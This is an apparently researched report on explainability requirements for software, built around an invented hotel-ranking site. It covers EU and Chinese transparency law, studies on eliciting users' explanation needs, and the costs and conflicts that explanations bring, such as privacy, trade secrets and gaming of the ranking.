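
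The invented site could probably comply with Article 27 by adding a paragraph like this to its terms: "We rank hotels by how well they match your tastes, by value for money and by the commission they pay us. Your tastes count for half of the score because guests care most about them. Commission counts for a fifth because it pays for the service." This describes the formula but not its effect on this traveller's list, and travellers who do not open the terms will not see it. A team that wants travellers to understand the list in front of them has to require more than Article 27 does.

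The rules for adverts are stricter. Under Article 26, users must be able to see in real time that a particular item is an advert, on whose behalf it appears and who paid for it. They must also be able to reach, from the advert, the main parameters used to select them as its audience. A platform must therefore provide an explanation with each hotel advert, but for hotels in the ordinary results, this Act requires only a general explanation in the platform's terms.

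The largest services must also offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling, undergo independent audits and explain their algorithms to regulators (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission has designated Booking.com as one of these very large services. The Commission can fine such companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, while national authorities enforce the rules for smaller platforms. The courts have not yet settled whether users can themselves sue a platform for breaking the Act.

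Recent enforcement has focused more on how recommenders affect people than on how companies explain them. The European Commission objected to the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's feed in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (November 2026). The finding rests on the duties to assess and reduce risks, according to Telecompaper's *EU says TikTok feeds failing to protect users' mental health*. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a similar case about addictive features, including personalised recommendations. Explaining the recommenders more clearly in the terms and conditions would not have resolved either complaint.

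#### Search results in shops and on platforms

A 2019 directive added ranking rules to EU consumer law, and they have applied since May 2022. Online marketplaces must tell consumers the main parameters that determine the ranking of search results, and their relative importance. This information must be in a section that consumers can easily reach from the page with the offers, which is a better place than the terms and conditions, though the description is still general.

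The same directive banned search results that do not clearly disclose paid adverts or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. Under its recitals, which guide interpretation, such a payment can be indirect, such as a higher commission per transaction. If hotel A's owner agreed to pay more commission in return for a better position, the site should disclose this in the results. But if hotel A simply has a more expensive contract and the formula ranks it higher as a result, the site can argue that nobody paid *specifically* for the ranking. The traveller is in the same position either way, so a requirements engineer would do well to specify disclosure for both cases and leave the legal question to lawyers.

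The hotel owners are covered by a separate rule, Article 5 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation, which has applied since 2020. It requires platforms to state the main ranking parameters in their terms and give reasons for their relative importance. If businesses can pay to influence their position, the platform must say so and describe how payment affects ranking. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that these rules are meant only to protect businesses, whereas Article 27 of the Digital Services Act mainly protects consumers but also covers business users.

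This overlap may lead to the repeal of the regulation, which the Commission has proposed as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* gives the main reason as removing duplicate rules on matters such as ranking transparency, and Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal* likewise describes the package's repeals as consolidation. Some disclosure about payment could still be lost, because Article 27 does not mention payment and so requires a platform to disclose its effect only if payment is among the main parameters. The repeal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that three-way negotiations would follow.

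#### Decisions about a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to fewer cases but demands more in each. When a decision rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects someone, that person can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU explained what this phrase requires in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025.

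The case began when an Austrian customer failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. The information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good, so it did little to explain why she had failed. The Austrian court's expert thought that she should receive, among other things, the formula, the data about her and her score on each factor.

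The Court of Justice ruled that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula alone would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. For profiling of this kind, the Court suggested that it might be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

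The reasoning resembles the definitions in requirements engineering, because the information has to enable a particular person to understand something. The information also has to help people contest a decision, which they can't do without knowing the reasons for it. The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. If Dun & Bradstreet's real profiling differed from the equal weighting it described to the customer, the company has to explain the difference.

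Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. The full reasons must therefore exist in a form that engineers can hand over, even if the customer never sees them.

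A list of hotels probably does not affect anyone enough to trigger this right, but the example shows a limitation of the Court's suggestion. The site could truthfully tell the traveller that hotel B would have come first if their match with it had been above 0.86 instead of 0.8. This is roughly the kind of counterfactual the Court had in mind, because the match rating depends on the traveller's personal data, but it leaves out commission. The site could just as truthfully say that hotel B would have come first if hotel A's commission rating had been below 0.85 instead of 1.0. The traveller would most like to know about the commission, but a duty that concerns the use of *personal data* does not clearly require the site to disclose it.

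Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, such as software that filters job applications or assesses people's creditworthiness. The right applies even if the decision is not fully automated. People can demand an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system has to provide the explanation, not the company that built it, so buyers of such software need to make explanations part of what they order. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

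The list of high-risk uses does not include hotel search or recommender systems as a class. Fabbri asks in a thesis whether leaving them out was a missed opportunity. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* explains that the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments could postpone them. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, published by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the legislators adopted that package on 8 July, and it was to enter into force on 27 July. Anyone planning to rely on Article 86 will therefore need to check the dates in the amended text.

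#### A Chinese comparison

China has separate rules for recommendation algorithms. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation services, in force since March 2022, require providers to tell users conspicuously when a service uses such algorithms and to publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. Users must be able to switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics. If an algorithm has a major influence on a user's rights or interests, the provider must also give that user an explanation.

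A single Chinese regulation requires a general description of the algorithm, a user control and an explanation of significant effects on individuals, which the EU spreads over several laws. It also requires providers to disclose the algorithm's *purpose*, whereas Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the criteria and the reasons for their importance. The invented site would therefore have to disclose that its ranking is partly there to earn commission. The Chinese regulation requires every provider to let users opt out of personalisation, while the Digital Services Act requires this only of the largest services.

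### AI assistants that recommend products

A traveller can now ask an AI assistant for a hotel instead of searching a booking site. The assistant may recommend one hotel and explain that it is quiet and close to the station. But this explanation is output from the same model, and it may have little to do with why the model picked that hotel over another. The traveller also sees even less of what the system left out than on a page of ranked results.

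Advertising gives the operator another interest in what the assistant recommends. In January 2026 OpenAI announced it would test adverts in ChatGPT in the United States. It said it would label them, keep them separate from the answers and let users find out why they were seeing a particular advert. It also promised that adverts would not influence the answers. That promise addresses the right worry, but users cannot verify it from the conversation, for much the same reason that the traveller cannot see the commission in the list.

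The existing rules fit assistants imperfectly. Peers reports that in August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online *search engine*. This status brings duties such as offering a recommender option without profiling, publishing a repository of advertising data and explaining algorithms to regulators. However, Articles 26 and 27, which entitle users to explanations of adverts and recommendations, address providers of "online platforms". On a literal reading, the regulator may get an explanation of how ChatGPT recommends hotels, but users have no right to one under those articles.

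Consumer law may not fill the gap. Its ban on undisclosed paid placement should help if an assistant's answer counts as a search result. But its general duty to describe ranking parameters exempts search engines, because the Platform-to-Business Regulation already requires them to publish a description. If the EU repeals that regulation without moving its disclosure duty elsewhere, an assistant that counts only as a search engine might not have to tell the public how it ranks what it recommends. A team building an assistant can still write its own requirement, which would need to cover at least whether anybody paid for the recommendation, what the assistant assumed about the user, and which options it considered before recommending one.

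## Finding out what users need explained

A team has to find out what its users do not understand before it can write an explainability requirement. It can ask them, read their complaints or watch them use the software. These methods produce different lists of needs. On the invented hotel site, all of them can miss the most important need, which is to explain that commission affects the ranking, because travellers who don't know this have no reason to ask about it.

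### Asking people whether they want explanations

In a survey in late 2018, Chazette and Schneider asked people to imagine that they were travelling a familiar route and their navigation app suggested a different one from usual. Respondents then said how interested they would be in an explanation. Of the 171 people who started the survey, 107 finished it, 90 of them in Brazil and 17 in Germany. Everyone answered for a phone app used on public transport, and the 20 people who also had a navigation system in a vehicle answered again for that. In 91 of the 127 answers (72%), people were interested or extremely interested. The share was 67% for the phone and 95% for the vehicle, where people have less time to decide.

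Most people said a good explanation would tell them why the route had changed or what information the change was based on. Only 12% of the points they raised were about the software's reasoning. Two thirds of participants wanted explanations only on request, and another 28% only when something exceptional happened.

Chazette and Schneider also asked for three advantages and three disadvantages of receiving explanations. The most common advantage was a better understanding of the system (47 of 231 statements), followed by a better experience (30) and easier use (25). The most common disadvantage was unnecessary information (48 of 177), followed by annoyance (35) and interference with using the software (28). Another 24 statements raised the concern that a badly written explanation would make things harder to understand. Because the question asked everyone for both, the counts show what people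 can think of but not how much it would matter to them in practice.

In *Are Explanations Always Important?*, Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012) found much less interest in explanations. They interviewed 21 people about everyday systems that adapt to their users, such as YouTube and Amazon, and had 14 people keep a diary for two weeks. The diarists wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries. People tended to feel that looking at an explanation wouldn't be worth it. Chazette and Schneider add that most of these users understood the general idea behind a system's behaviour but little of the reasoning behind its more complex decisions. So people may not want an explanation even when they don't fully understand a system.

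The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one study counted answers about a single event and the other counted diary entries. If someone writes one entry a day and has a 7% chance of wanting an explanation each time, the chance of wanting at least one within two weeks is 1 − 0.93¹⁴, or about 64%. Most people could therefore want an explanation occasionally, even if they rarely want one on any given day.

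The situations also differed. Chazette and Schneider chose one in which the software does something unexpected, whereas the diaries covered ordinary use, in which most things go as people expect. Saying yes in a questionnaire also takes almost no effort, while reading an explanation on YouTube delays the video. When Chazette and Schneider asked about real trouble with software that people used regularly, only 24 participants described a case, and 19 of the answers were usable. That question was optional, so some people may have skipped it.

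No study has separated these causes. For the hotel site, the diary result is probably the better guide to how often travellers would open an explanation, because browsing hotels is more like browsing videos than like being sent on an unexpected detour. The diary result is a poor guide to whether travellers understand the ranking.

### Why people say yes

People who are asked whether they want a particular explanation tend to say yes because they see no downside, without thinking of the clutter or the extra reading. *Identifying Explanation Needs* describes this as the "why-not mentality". If the hotel site's team asks travellers "Would you like to know why each hotel is where it is?", most will probably say yes, so the team will learn very little.

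An open question such as "What would you like us to explain?" avoids this problem, but travellers then have to imagine using the site and guess what would puzzle them. People judge imagined situations less accurately than real ones, which researchers call hypothetical bias. The bias is worst when the software does not exist yet, which is when a team most wants its requirements.

*Quantifying the Demand for Explainability* (Weber, Hußmann and Eiband) presents a survey scale for measuring how strongly people want explanations across domains and user groups. A common scale makes the answers easier to compare, but it still measures only how much people say they want explanations.

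One way to avoid both biases is to make explanations available everywhere and count which ones people open, since opening one takes real time and attention. When researchers tried this in a modified social media app, people most often needed guidance on how to use the app, according to Droste and colleagues. *Identifying Explanation Needs* calls the method impractical because somebody must first write explanations for every part of the system. A team could still try it on one page. The hotel site could put a "Why this order?" link above the results for a week and count the clicks. But a low count would not show that travellers understand the order, since those who trust the list have no reason to click.

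### Collecting real confusion

Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, tried to reduce both biases by asking about past experiences. In early 2023 they asked 84 people to name the three programs they had used most recently and say, among other things, what had confused or frustrated them. The researchers then decided which answers contained a need for explanation. Some needs were explicit, such as a question about how to quote a group message, and others were implicit, such as a remark that some functions were not obvious. They found 315 needs and sorted them into five categories. The questions in the last column of this table are invented examples from the hotel site.

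| Category | Needs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 159 | 50.5% | How do I show only hotels near the station? |
| System behaviour | 95 | 30.2% | Why is hotel A above hotel B? |
| Domain knowledge | 27 | 8.6% | What is a resort fee? |
| Privacy and security | 23 | 7.3% | Can hotels see my earlier bookings? |
| User interface | 11 | 3.5% | Why has the map moved? |

Engineers can use such a taxonomy as a checklist, so that they don't forget about resort fees while thinking about the ranking. The frequency of each category is less useful for setting priorities, because people can report only the confusion they notice. They know when they can't find a filter, but not when they wrongly believe that hotel A suits them best. Only 15 of the 315 needs (4.8%) concerned an algorithm or its output, so a team that went by frequency would explain the search filters long before the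 ranking.

The implicit needs raise a different problem, because a person who finds a menu confusing may need a better menu, not an explanation of the existing one. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (Unterbusch, Sadeghi et al., 2023) makes a similar distinction in its taxonomy. A need for explanation is a *primary concern* if the user's only problem is a lack of knowledge, and a *secondary concern* if something else is wrong too. In the second case, an explanation may help the user understand the situation but will not fix it. For example, "Why is hotel A first?" is a primary concern, while "Why do you keep showing me hotels I can't afford?" is probably a secondary one.

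They developed the taxonomy from 1,730 reviews of eight apps and then applied it to a larger set of 5,564 reviews, which included the first. Only 285 of these (5.1%) indicated a need for explanation. In 52% of the 285, the user mainly wanted an explanation of how to use the app, of something it did in normal operation, or of business matters such as its purpose, price or use of data. The rest came from users who were mainly unhappy with the app (32%) or had run into an error (15%). The proportions varied a lot between apps. Of 99 reviews of YouTube, 12 indicated a need for explanation, and half of those came from people dissatisfied with the service.

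People write reviews unprompted, about things that matter to them, in their own words and after using the real product. But writing a review takes effort, so reviews over-represent problems that made people angry. Unterbusch and colleagues add that people who struggle with technology may be less likely to write one.

Since about 19 in 20 reviews contain no need, teams would like software to find the ones that do. Unterbusch and colleagues trained a language model to do this and report a weighted score of 86% on 486 reviews of four apps that it had not seen. The score combines recall, the share of real needs that the model finds, with precision, the share of flagged reviews that contain a need. The researchers gave recall far more weight because needs are rare and easy to miss. With this weighting, flagging all 486 reviews would score about 95%. The 86% is therefore evidence that the model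 finds most needs, but not that it saves much reading.

People also disagree about what counts as a need. When two people labelled the same 485 reviews, they agreed on 95%, but mostly on reviews that contained no need. Of the 37 reviews in which at least one of them saw a need, both saw one in only 13. A team that uses reviews should have more than one person read the doubtful ones. The team also has to find someone who knows the information users are missing. *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews* (2025) describes a process for navigation apps in which a filter sorts reviews by their words and phrases, engineers check the result, and interviews help identify where in the company to get the missing information.

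Unterbusch and colleagues count a need only if the user asks a question or requests an explanation. That makes sense for reviews, which show a lack of understanding only when the reviewer expresses it. But a requirements engineer needs a wider definition that includes any lack of understanding an explanation could remove. The traveller who knows nothing about the commission has a need in this wider sense, but collecting complaints won't reveal it.

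Engineers can look for such needs by starting from the software. *Cases for Explainable Software Systems* derives its taxonomy from scenarios and earlier research instead of users' statements. It lists situations in which a system ignores a command, fails, or acts on information the user lacks. In one scenario, Bob wants to wash the dishes before dinner, but the dishwasher will not start because he once set a rule to save electricity at peak times. The paper also suggests that an explanation matters more when the behaviour is complex, costly or rare.

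On the hotel site, a team could use the list to look for facts about the site that might surprise travellers if they knew them. It would find that an advert stays at the top even when the traveller sorts by price, and that commission counts for a fifth of the score. The team can find surprises this way that travellers haven't noticed, but only those its engineers can imagine, and it can't tell which of them travellers would care about. It would still have to test its guesses with travellers, for example by asking them why they think hotel A comes first and comparing their answers with the formula.

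A persona is a description of an invented person who stands for a group of users, and it summarises what a team has learned about that group. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder, 2025) recounts how Ramos and colleagues created five personas from the questionnaire answers of 61 users. The hotel site might have one persona who books every week and wants a single line of explanation, and another who books once a year and needs the terms explained. Personas help a team work out who the representative addressee is, but any faults in the answers carry over to the personas. For example, if everyone who answered the questionnaire said yes to explanations, every persona will want them.

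### Interviews, focus groups and surveys compared

Klünder compared three ways of collecting employees' needs for explanation at a large German IT consulting company where they all used the same web-based personnel software. The study used two focus groups of six people each, 18 interviews and an online survey. Of the 895 people who started the survey, 277 finished it and 188 gave usable answers.

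Klünder also varied when participants saw the taxonomy of Droste and colleagues. One focus group and nine interviewees used it from the start. The others, and everyone in the survey, first answered freely and then used the taxonomy to think of more needs. The table shows the results for this second procedure.

| Method | Participants | Distinct needs | Distinct needs per participant | Hours of people's time | Distinct needs per hour |
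|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus group | 6 | 27 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Interviews | 9 | 133 | 14.8 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Survey | 188 | 364 | 1.9 | 39.0 | 9.3 |

The survey produced the longest list, but each interviewee contributed more than seven times as many distinct needs as each survey participant. Interviews were also slightly more efficient per hour than the other methods. The hours cover only the collection of needs, so they understate the work a survey takes, because somebody then has to read and sort hundreds of short answers. The survey's 188 participants mentioned 471 needs, nearly a quarter of them repeats, though repeats are still useful for showing which problems are common. The poor result for focus groups is less certain, as Klünder held only one under each procedure.

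Interviewees who saw the taxonomy from the start named 11.7 distinct needs each on average, compared with 14.8 for those who saw it later. Klünder plausibly suggests that seeing the taxonomy early limits what people think of, but the two groups consisted of nine different people each, so the difference may also come from the people. The comparison within the second group is more reliable. Its members named 96 distinct needs before they saw the taxonomy and reached 133 after about four more hours of work with it. They had named the first 96 slightly faster, at 12.7 an hour.

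The methods also yielded different needs. Of the 133 needs from these interviews, 105 came up in neither the survey nor the focus group. Klünder takes this as a reason to combine methods. The small overlap also suggests that none of the lists was complete and that a second round of interviews might well have turned up more. Some of the difference may come from how finely the needs were divided, which one engineer mostly decided.

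Domain knowledge accounted for 41% of the needs in these interviews and 28% in the survey, compared with 8.6% in the study of everyday software, presumably because personnel software is full of terms and rules that employees don't know. So a team cannot apply the shares from one kind of software to another. A high count can also reflect gaps in the software. In the survey, 58 of the 364 distinct needs concerned missing features, which the company might do better to add than to explain.

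For the hotel site, Klünder's results support a few interviews that start with open questions and then use a taxonomy, followed by a short survey to find out how common the needs are. But the employees were talking about software they already had, and Klünder counted the needs they named, so the study cannot show whether those were the most important ones.

### Watching people use the software

People sometimes show by their behaviour that they are confused, even if they would never mention it in an interview. *Identifying Explanation Needs* asked 66 people to recall moments when they had needed an explanation and to describe what they had done and felt. From their answers, it compiled 17 signs in users' behaviour, eight events in the system and 14 emotional or physical reactions. One sign is repeated error. Someone who enters a wrong password once has probably mistyped it, but someone who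 does so several times may need an explanation.

A team can record many of these signs automatically, with far less effort than interviews take. However, the participants described only moments when they needed an explanation, so the study cannot show how often people do the same things when they don't need one. A traveller who keeps switching between hotels A and B may be puzzled by the ranking or may just be comparing the breakfasts.

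Deters, Droste and Schneider, in *On the Pulse of Requirements Elicitation*, looked for physical signs that someone needs an explanation. Nine people wore a watch with biometric sensors while they worked in Microsoft Excel. Three of the tasks were meant to confuse them: rotating text by 45 degrees, drawing a graph that came out differently from the one in the instructions, and creating a pivot table without being told what that was. The researchers judged from screen recordings when somebody needed an explanation. By this measure, five people needed one for the text rotation, seven for the graph and nobody for the pivot table.

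Heart rate and skin temperature did not help detect when participants needed an explanation. Sudden changes in the blood volume pulse coincided with only one of the five needs in the first task, but with six of the seven in the second. However, 73% of these changes occurred when nobody needed an explanation. Peaks in skin conductance, which rises with stress, were more specific, with 13 of 19 occurring at a moment of need. But they coincided with only one of the five needs in the first task and four of the seven in the second, and four participants had no peaks.

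These figures come from only nine people, so they are a first indication. The recordings are also an uncertain standard, because a long pause may mean confusion or just thought, and the researchers did not ask participants which it was. *Identifying Explanation Needs*, by some of the same researchers, concludes that biometric data cannot yet reliably detect when users need an explanation.

### Needs that appear only in use

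*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18-month study of a development team in Norway. The team's system estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video, and the developers wanted to know what explanations clinicians would need to trust the estimate. They first asked the clinicians, who could not say, even when they saw mock-ups. The clinicians had little experience with AI and were focused on their patients.

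So the team showed the clinicians the estimate without any explanation and waited for questions. To avoid affecting treatment, it did this only after they had decided what to do next. For the first infant, the system estimated a risk of 1%. The clinicians agreed, shrugged and asked nothing. For the second, it again estimated 1%, but they were slightly worried about the child. One of them, called Hanne in the study, asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video.

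The team then spent three days watching the clinicians work. When the clinicians disagreed about an infant, one of them replayed a few seconds of video until the others saw what she meant. So the developers drew a graph of the estimated risk for each five-second stretch. When the system estimated a risk of 8% for the third infant, Hanne and a colleague went straight to the last 30 seconds, where the graph was highest. They found a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence if there are no other signs.

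The clinicians wanted a way to compare the model's estimate with their own judgement, not the technical account of the model that the developers had expected them to want. The comparison remained useful when the two differed sharply. For the eighth infant, the system estimated a risk of 76%, while the clinicians judged the risk to be low. They watched the video again and assessed the infant again. They still saw no clear signs of the condition but decided to keep a closer watch on the child.

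The study is small, with nine infants and three clinicians, and it does not show that the graph led to better diagnoses. The graph also shows where the model detected a risk but not why. But the study shows in detail how people may not express a need until they have used a system and disagreed with it.

Sporsem and colleagues see a clear tension between their experience and the finding that interviews are the most efficient method. But the employees in Klünder's study were discussing familiar software and could remember what had puzzled them, while the clinicians had to imagine a system unlike any they had used. Interviews may therefore work well for software users already know, while a prototype may be necessary for an unfamiliar kind of system.

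The clinicians' silence over the first infant also explains why the commission is so hard to discover. They asked nothing while the system agreed with them, and they could notice a disagreement only because they had already examined the child. Travellers usually have no opinion about the three hotels before seeing the list, so they notice no disagreement when hotel A comes first.

The team could change that with a test that gives travellers the facts about the three hotels in random order, asks them to rank the hotels by suitability, and only then shows them the site's list. Someone who has put hotel B first would then have a reason to ask why the site ranks hotel A higher. The test would give the team a chance to hear that question, though it would not show how often travellers would read an explanation in normal use.

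### Generating requirements from reviews

After finding a need for explanation, a team has to turn it into a requirement. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews*, tested whether a language model could do this, using 58 reviews of the Spotify app that contained such a need. For each review, ChatGPT 3.5 removed the emotional and superfluous parts, wrote a requirement beginning "The system must explain", and then wrote an explanation to meet it. Four requirements engineers from a manufacturer of industrial automation did the same by hand.

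Eight other engineers from the company then compared the two requirements for each review without knowing which was which. They chose the handwritten one 296 times and the generated one 168 times, judging mostly by relevance and correctness. Fourteen users compared the explanations and showed a weaker preference, choosing the handwritten version 447 times and the generated one 365 times. The users often disagreed with one another.

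When the same eight engineers used the tool themselves, the time they needed for four reviews fell from more than five and a half minutes to about three. All of them wanted to use it again, and each was at least as confident in the requirements produced with the tool as in those written by hand. Yet in the blind comparison, they had chosen the handwritten requirements almost two-thirds of the time. A team that relies on its engineers' confidence may therefore accept weak requirements.

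A current model would probably write better requirements than ChatGPT 3.5, but it would not solve the problem of missing information. A review contains a user's question but not the answer, and ChatGPT had to write its explanations without access to Spotify's system. The engineers who wrote the other explanations did not work for Spotify either, so when participants judged an explanation "correct", they often meant that it sounded right.

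If a traveller writes in a review, "Why is this hotel always at the top?", a model could easily derive the sensible requirement that the system must explain why a hotel comes first. But if the model then had to write the explanation without seeing the ranking formula, it might well write "matches your tastes" and leave out the commission in the formula.

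## What explanations cost and which other requirements they conflict with

Suppose the hotel site's team learns that travellers need to know about the commission, and plans to add a note beside each hotel. The note will take up space on the page and take time to read. It will also reveal something about the formula to hotel owners and competitors. Somebody has to build it and keep it up to date. The team can look up most of these problems in advance, because requirements engineers keep catalogues of how one quality affects another.

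### The catalogue of 57 qualities

Chazette and colleagues cite a survey that found 102 such catalogues, covering 86 non-functional requirements. None of the catalogues dealt with explainability. In 2021 they published one that does, based on their literature review. It lists 57 qualities that explainability may affect.

| Effect of explainability | Number | Qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 36 | Accountability, auditability, compliance, correctness, customer loyalty, debugging, decision justification, effectiveness, ethics, fairness, guidance, human-machine cooperation, knowledge discovery, learnability, mental-model accuracy, model optimisation, perceived usefulness, perceived value, persuasiveness, predictability, privacy awareness, reliability, robustness, scrutability, support for decisions, system acceptance, testability, transferability, transparency, trustworthiness, user awareness,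 user control, user performance, user satisfaction, validation, verifiability |
| Harms | 7 | Adaptability, complexity, development cost, efficiency, extensibility, real-time capability, trade secrets |
| Can do either | 14 | Accuracy, confidence in the system, maintainability, performance, portability, privacy, safety, security, stakeholder trust, understandability, usability, user effectiveness, user efficiency, user experience |

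Harming complexity or development cost means increasing it. Many of the 36 benefits overlap, such as transparency and user awareness, so the case for explanations is weaker than that number makes it look. One listed benefit, persuasiveness, may help the site more than the traveller. Older catalogues most often mention performance, security, usability and reliability, and explainability can harm the first three.

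Seven requirements engineers, only one of them a practitioner, checked the list of qualities. Without seeing the effects reported in the literature, they judged how explainability might affect each quality in some briefly described systems. They broadly agreed with the literature, but they expected explainability only to harm privacy, security and performance, while the papers had also reported benefits for all three.

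To use the catalogue, a team lists the qualities that matter in its project, looks up how explainability may affect them, and asks whether those effects would occur in its own design. If a quality would suffer, the team can change the explanation, drop it or accept the loss. Some teams draw the result as a softgoal graph, a diagram that shows which design options help or hurt which aims. In a study by Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, two practitioners at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck tried this for a driver-assistance feature. The graphs helped them think about trade-offs, but were complex and hard to manage without a settled picture of the system.

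### Cluttered pages and lost time

Explanations can help people find what they want. But they can also overwhelm users with information and spoil the design of the page, according to papers that Chazette and colleagues reviewed. Reading an explanation takes time, though it may save time overall if it speeds up the decision. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) also warns that extra information may reduce usability when it does not fit what users need.

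The time it takes to read the notes grows with the length of the list. If a traveller needs five seconds to read each note, three notes take 15 seconds. On a page of 26 hotels, the average in the Expedia data, the notes would take more than two minutes, and few travellers would read them all.

One remedy is to show explanations on demand, which is what most people in Chazette and Schneider's survey wanted. A "Why this order?" link adds only three words to the page, but it only answers questions that travellers already have, and few would think to ask about the commission. Waiting until a traveller shows signs of confusion, like those collected in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, has the same weakness.

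The site could instead show a note about the commission only where it has moved a hotel up. It would rank the hotels twice, once with the commission term (A, B, C) and once without it (B, C, A). Only hotel A ranks higher with the commission, so only hotel A gets a note. The traveller sees one line without asking and can follow a link for the details.

### Privacy

An explanation of a personal recommendation may have to mention personal facts, which can harm the user's privacy. For example, "You often book hotels near casinos" is more informative than "Matches your tastes", but also more embarrassing if a colleague can see the screen. The same explanation can also make the traveller more aware of privacy, since they may not have known that the site was tracking this and can now object.

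Explaining the ranking to an auditor raises a privacy problem, because the site has to store match ratings, which are its estimates of each traveller's tastes. The auditor needs the ratings to recompute the scores, but usually not the names, so the site can store the ratings without the travellers' identities and delete them after a fixed period. On the results page, it can mention a broad category and keep the details in the traveller's account. Engineers can also write the privacy and explainability requirements in formal logic and use a computer to check whether a design can satisfy both, but somebody first has to decide which facts are private.

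### Trade secrets

Companies are reluctant to reveal how their models work. How much an explanation gives away depends on how exact it is. Suppose the site shows the three ratings and the total score of each hotel, but not the weights. A competitor can write the unknown weights of match, value and commission as *a*, *b* and *c*, and set up one equation per hotel:

0.6*a* + 0.5*b* + 1.0*c* = 0.65

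0.8*a* + 0.6*b* + 0.2*c* = 0.62

0.5*a* + 0.9*b* + 0.1*c* = 0.54

The only solution is *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.2, so the competitor can work out the whole formula from a single page of results. If the note says only that hotel B suits the traveller better and is better value but hotel A pays more commission, the competitor learns that commission can outweigh the other two factors, but cannot work out the weights.

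The less exact note is also easier for travellers to read, so secrecy and usability do not conflict here. But an auditor needs more than the note, so the site can give the note to travellers, the main factors to hotel owners, and the formula to an auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential. The ruling in the Dun & Bradstreet case allows a similar difference in access.

### Owners who game the formula

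Hotel B is only 0.03 behind hotel A. If its owner knows the formula, they can work out that raising its value rating from 0.6 to above 0.7 would put it first. They could do this by cutting the total price, which would be good for travellers. But if the site calculates value from the advertised price, the owner could lower that price and charge the difference as a resort fee at the desk, which would put hotel B first without making it any cheaper.

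So the harm depends on what the site measures. If it uses the full price including fees, the owner has to charge guests less to improve the rating. Disclosing the formula may then be useful, which is why the engineers at Fliggy wanted merchants to know how to improve their ranking. It is more dangerous to disclose signals that people can easily fake or avoid, such as those a site uses to recognise false reviews. A data scientist interviewed for *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* gave the example of software that detects fraudulent car insurance claims. If the insurer explained in detail why a claim looked fraudulent, fraudsters could learn how to get past the software. But the data scientist thought some explanation might still be necessary, partly for legal reasons.

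EU law makes a similar distinction for ranking on platforms. Search Engine Land's *New EU regulations compel more transparency for search rankings* reports that the Platform-to-Business Regulation requires platforms to state their main ranking parameters, but not to disclose algorithms or information that would with reasonable certainty let somebody deceive or harm consumers by manipulating the results. A vague fear of manipulation is therefore probably not a good enough reason to keep a main parameter secret. The recitals of the regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), add that a platform should give a business reasons for restricting it, for instance by lowering its ranking. The UK kept the duty to state the main parameters after leaving the EU (Better Regulation, *Article 5 Ranking*), so the EU's planned repeal would not remove it there.

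### Computing and development cost

Explanations use computing power and memory, add loading time, and sometimes require the system to log extra data. They also make the software harder to change later. In an example from Chazette and colleagues, new lending rules force a company to update both its financial software and the module that explains it. An explanation that relies on pictures may be unusable on a device that cannot show them.

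To explain the order of every pair of hotels on the page, the site needs three comparisons for three hotels, but 325 for 26. It can avoid most of this work by making a comparison only when a traveller asks for it. Maintenance probably takes more work. If the engineers add the cancellation policy as a fourth factor, they also have to update the notes, the help page and every translation. Generating the notes from the same weights and ratings as the ranking helps, because otherwise somebody will eventually change the formula and forget to update the notes.

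A team may also lose accuracy if it chooses a simpler model so that people can follow it. But explanations can help engineers make a model more accurate. Developers interviewed for *Industry Practitioners Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (2024) described collecting clearly irrelevant search results and using explainability tools to find out what caused them. If the hotel site's engineers need such tools anyway, the note for travellers takes less extra work than it seems to.

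### Directions without sizes

The catalogue gives the direction of each effect but not its size. It lists the same harm to performance whether an explanation delays the page by five milliseconds or five seconds. Chazette and colleagues used only qualitative analysis and picked one representative example from the literature for each effect, so an entry shows that somebody has reported or argued for the effect, but not how often it occurs.

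The team has to find out for itself how much time the explanatory notes add. If the results must appear within one second and currently take 0.8 seconds, the notes can add at most 0.2 seconds. The engineers can use a prototype to test whether the notes stay within that limit. They can also measure how long travellers take to choose a hotel with and without the notes.

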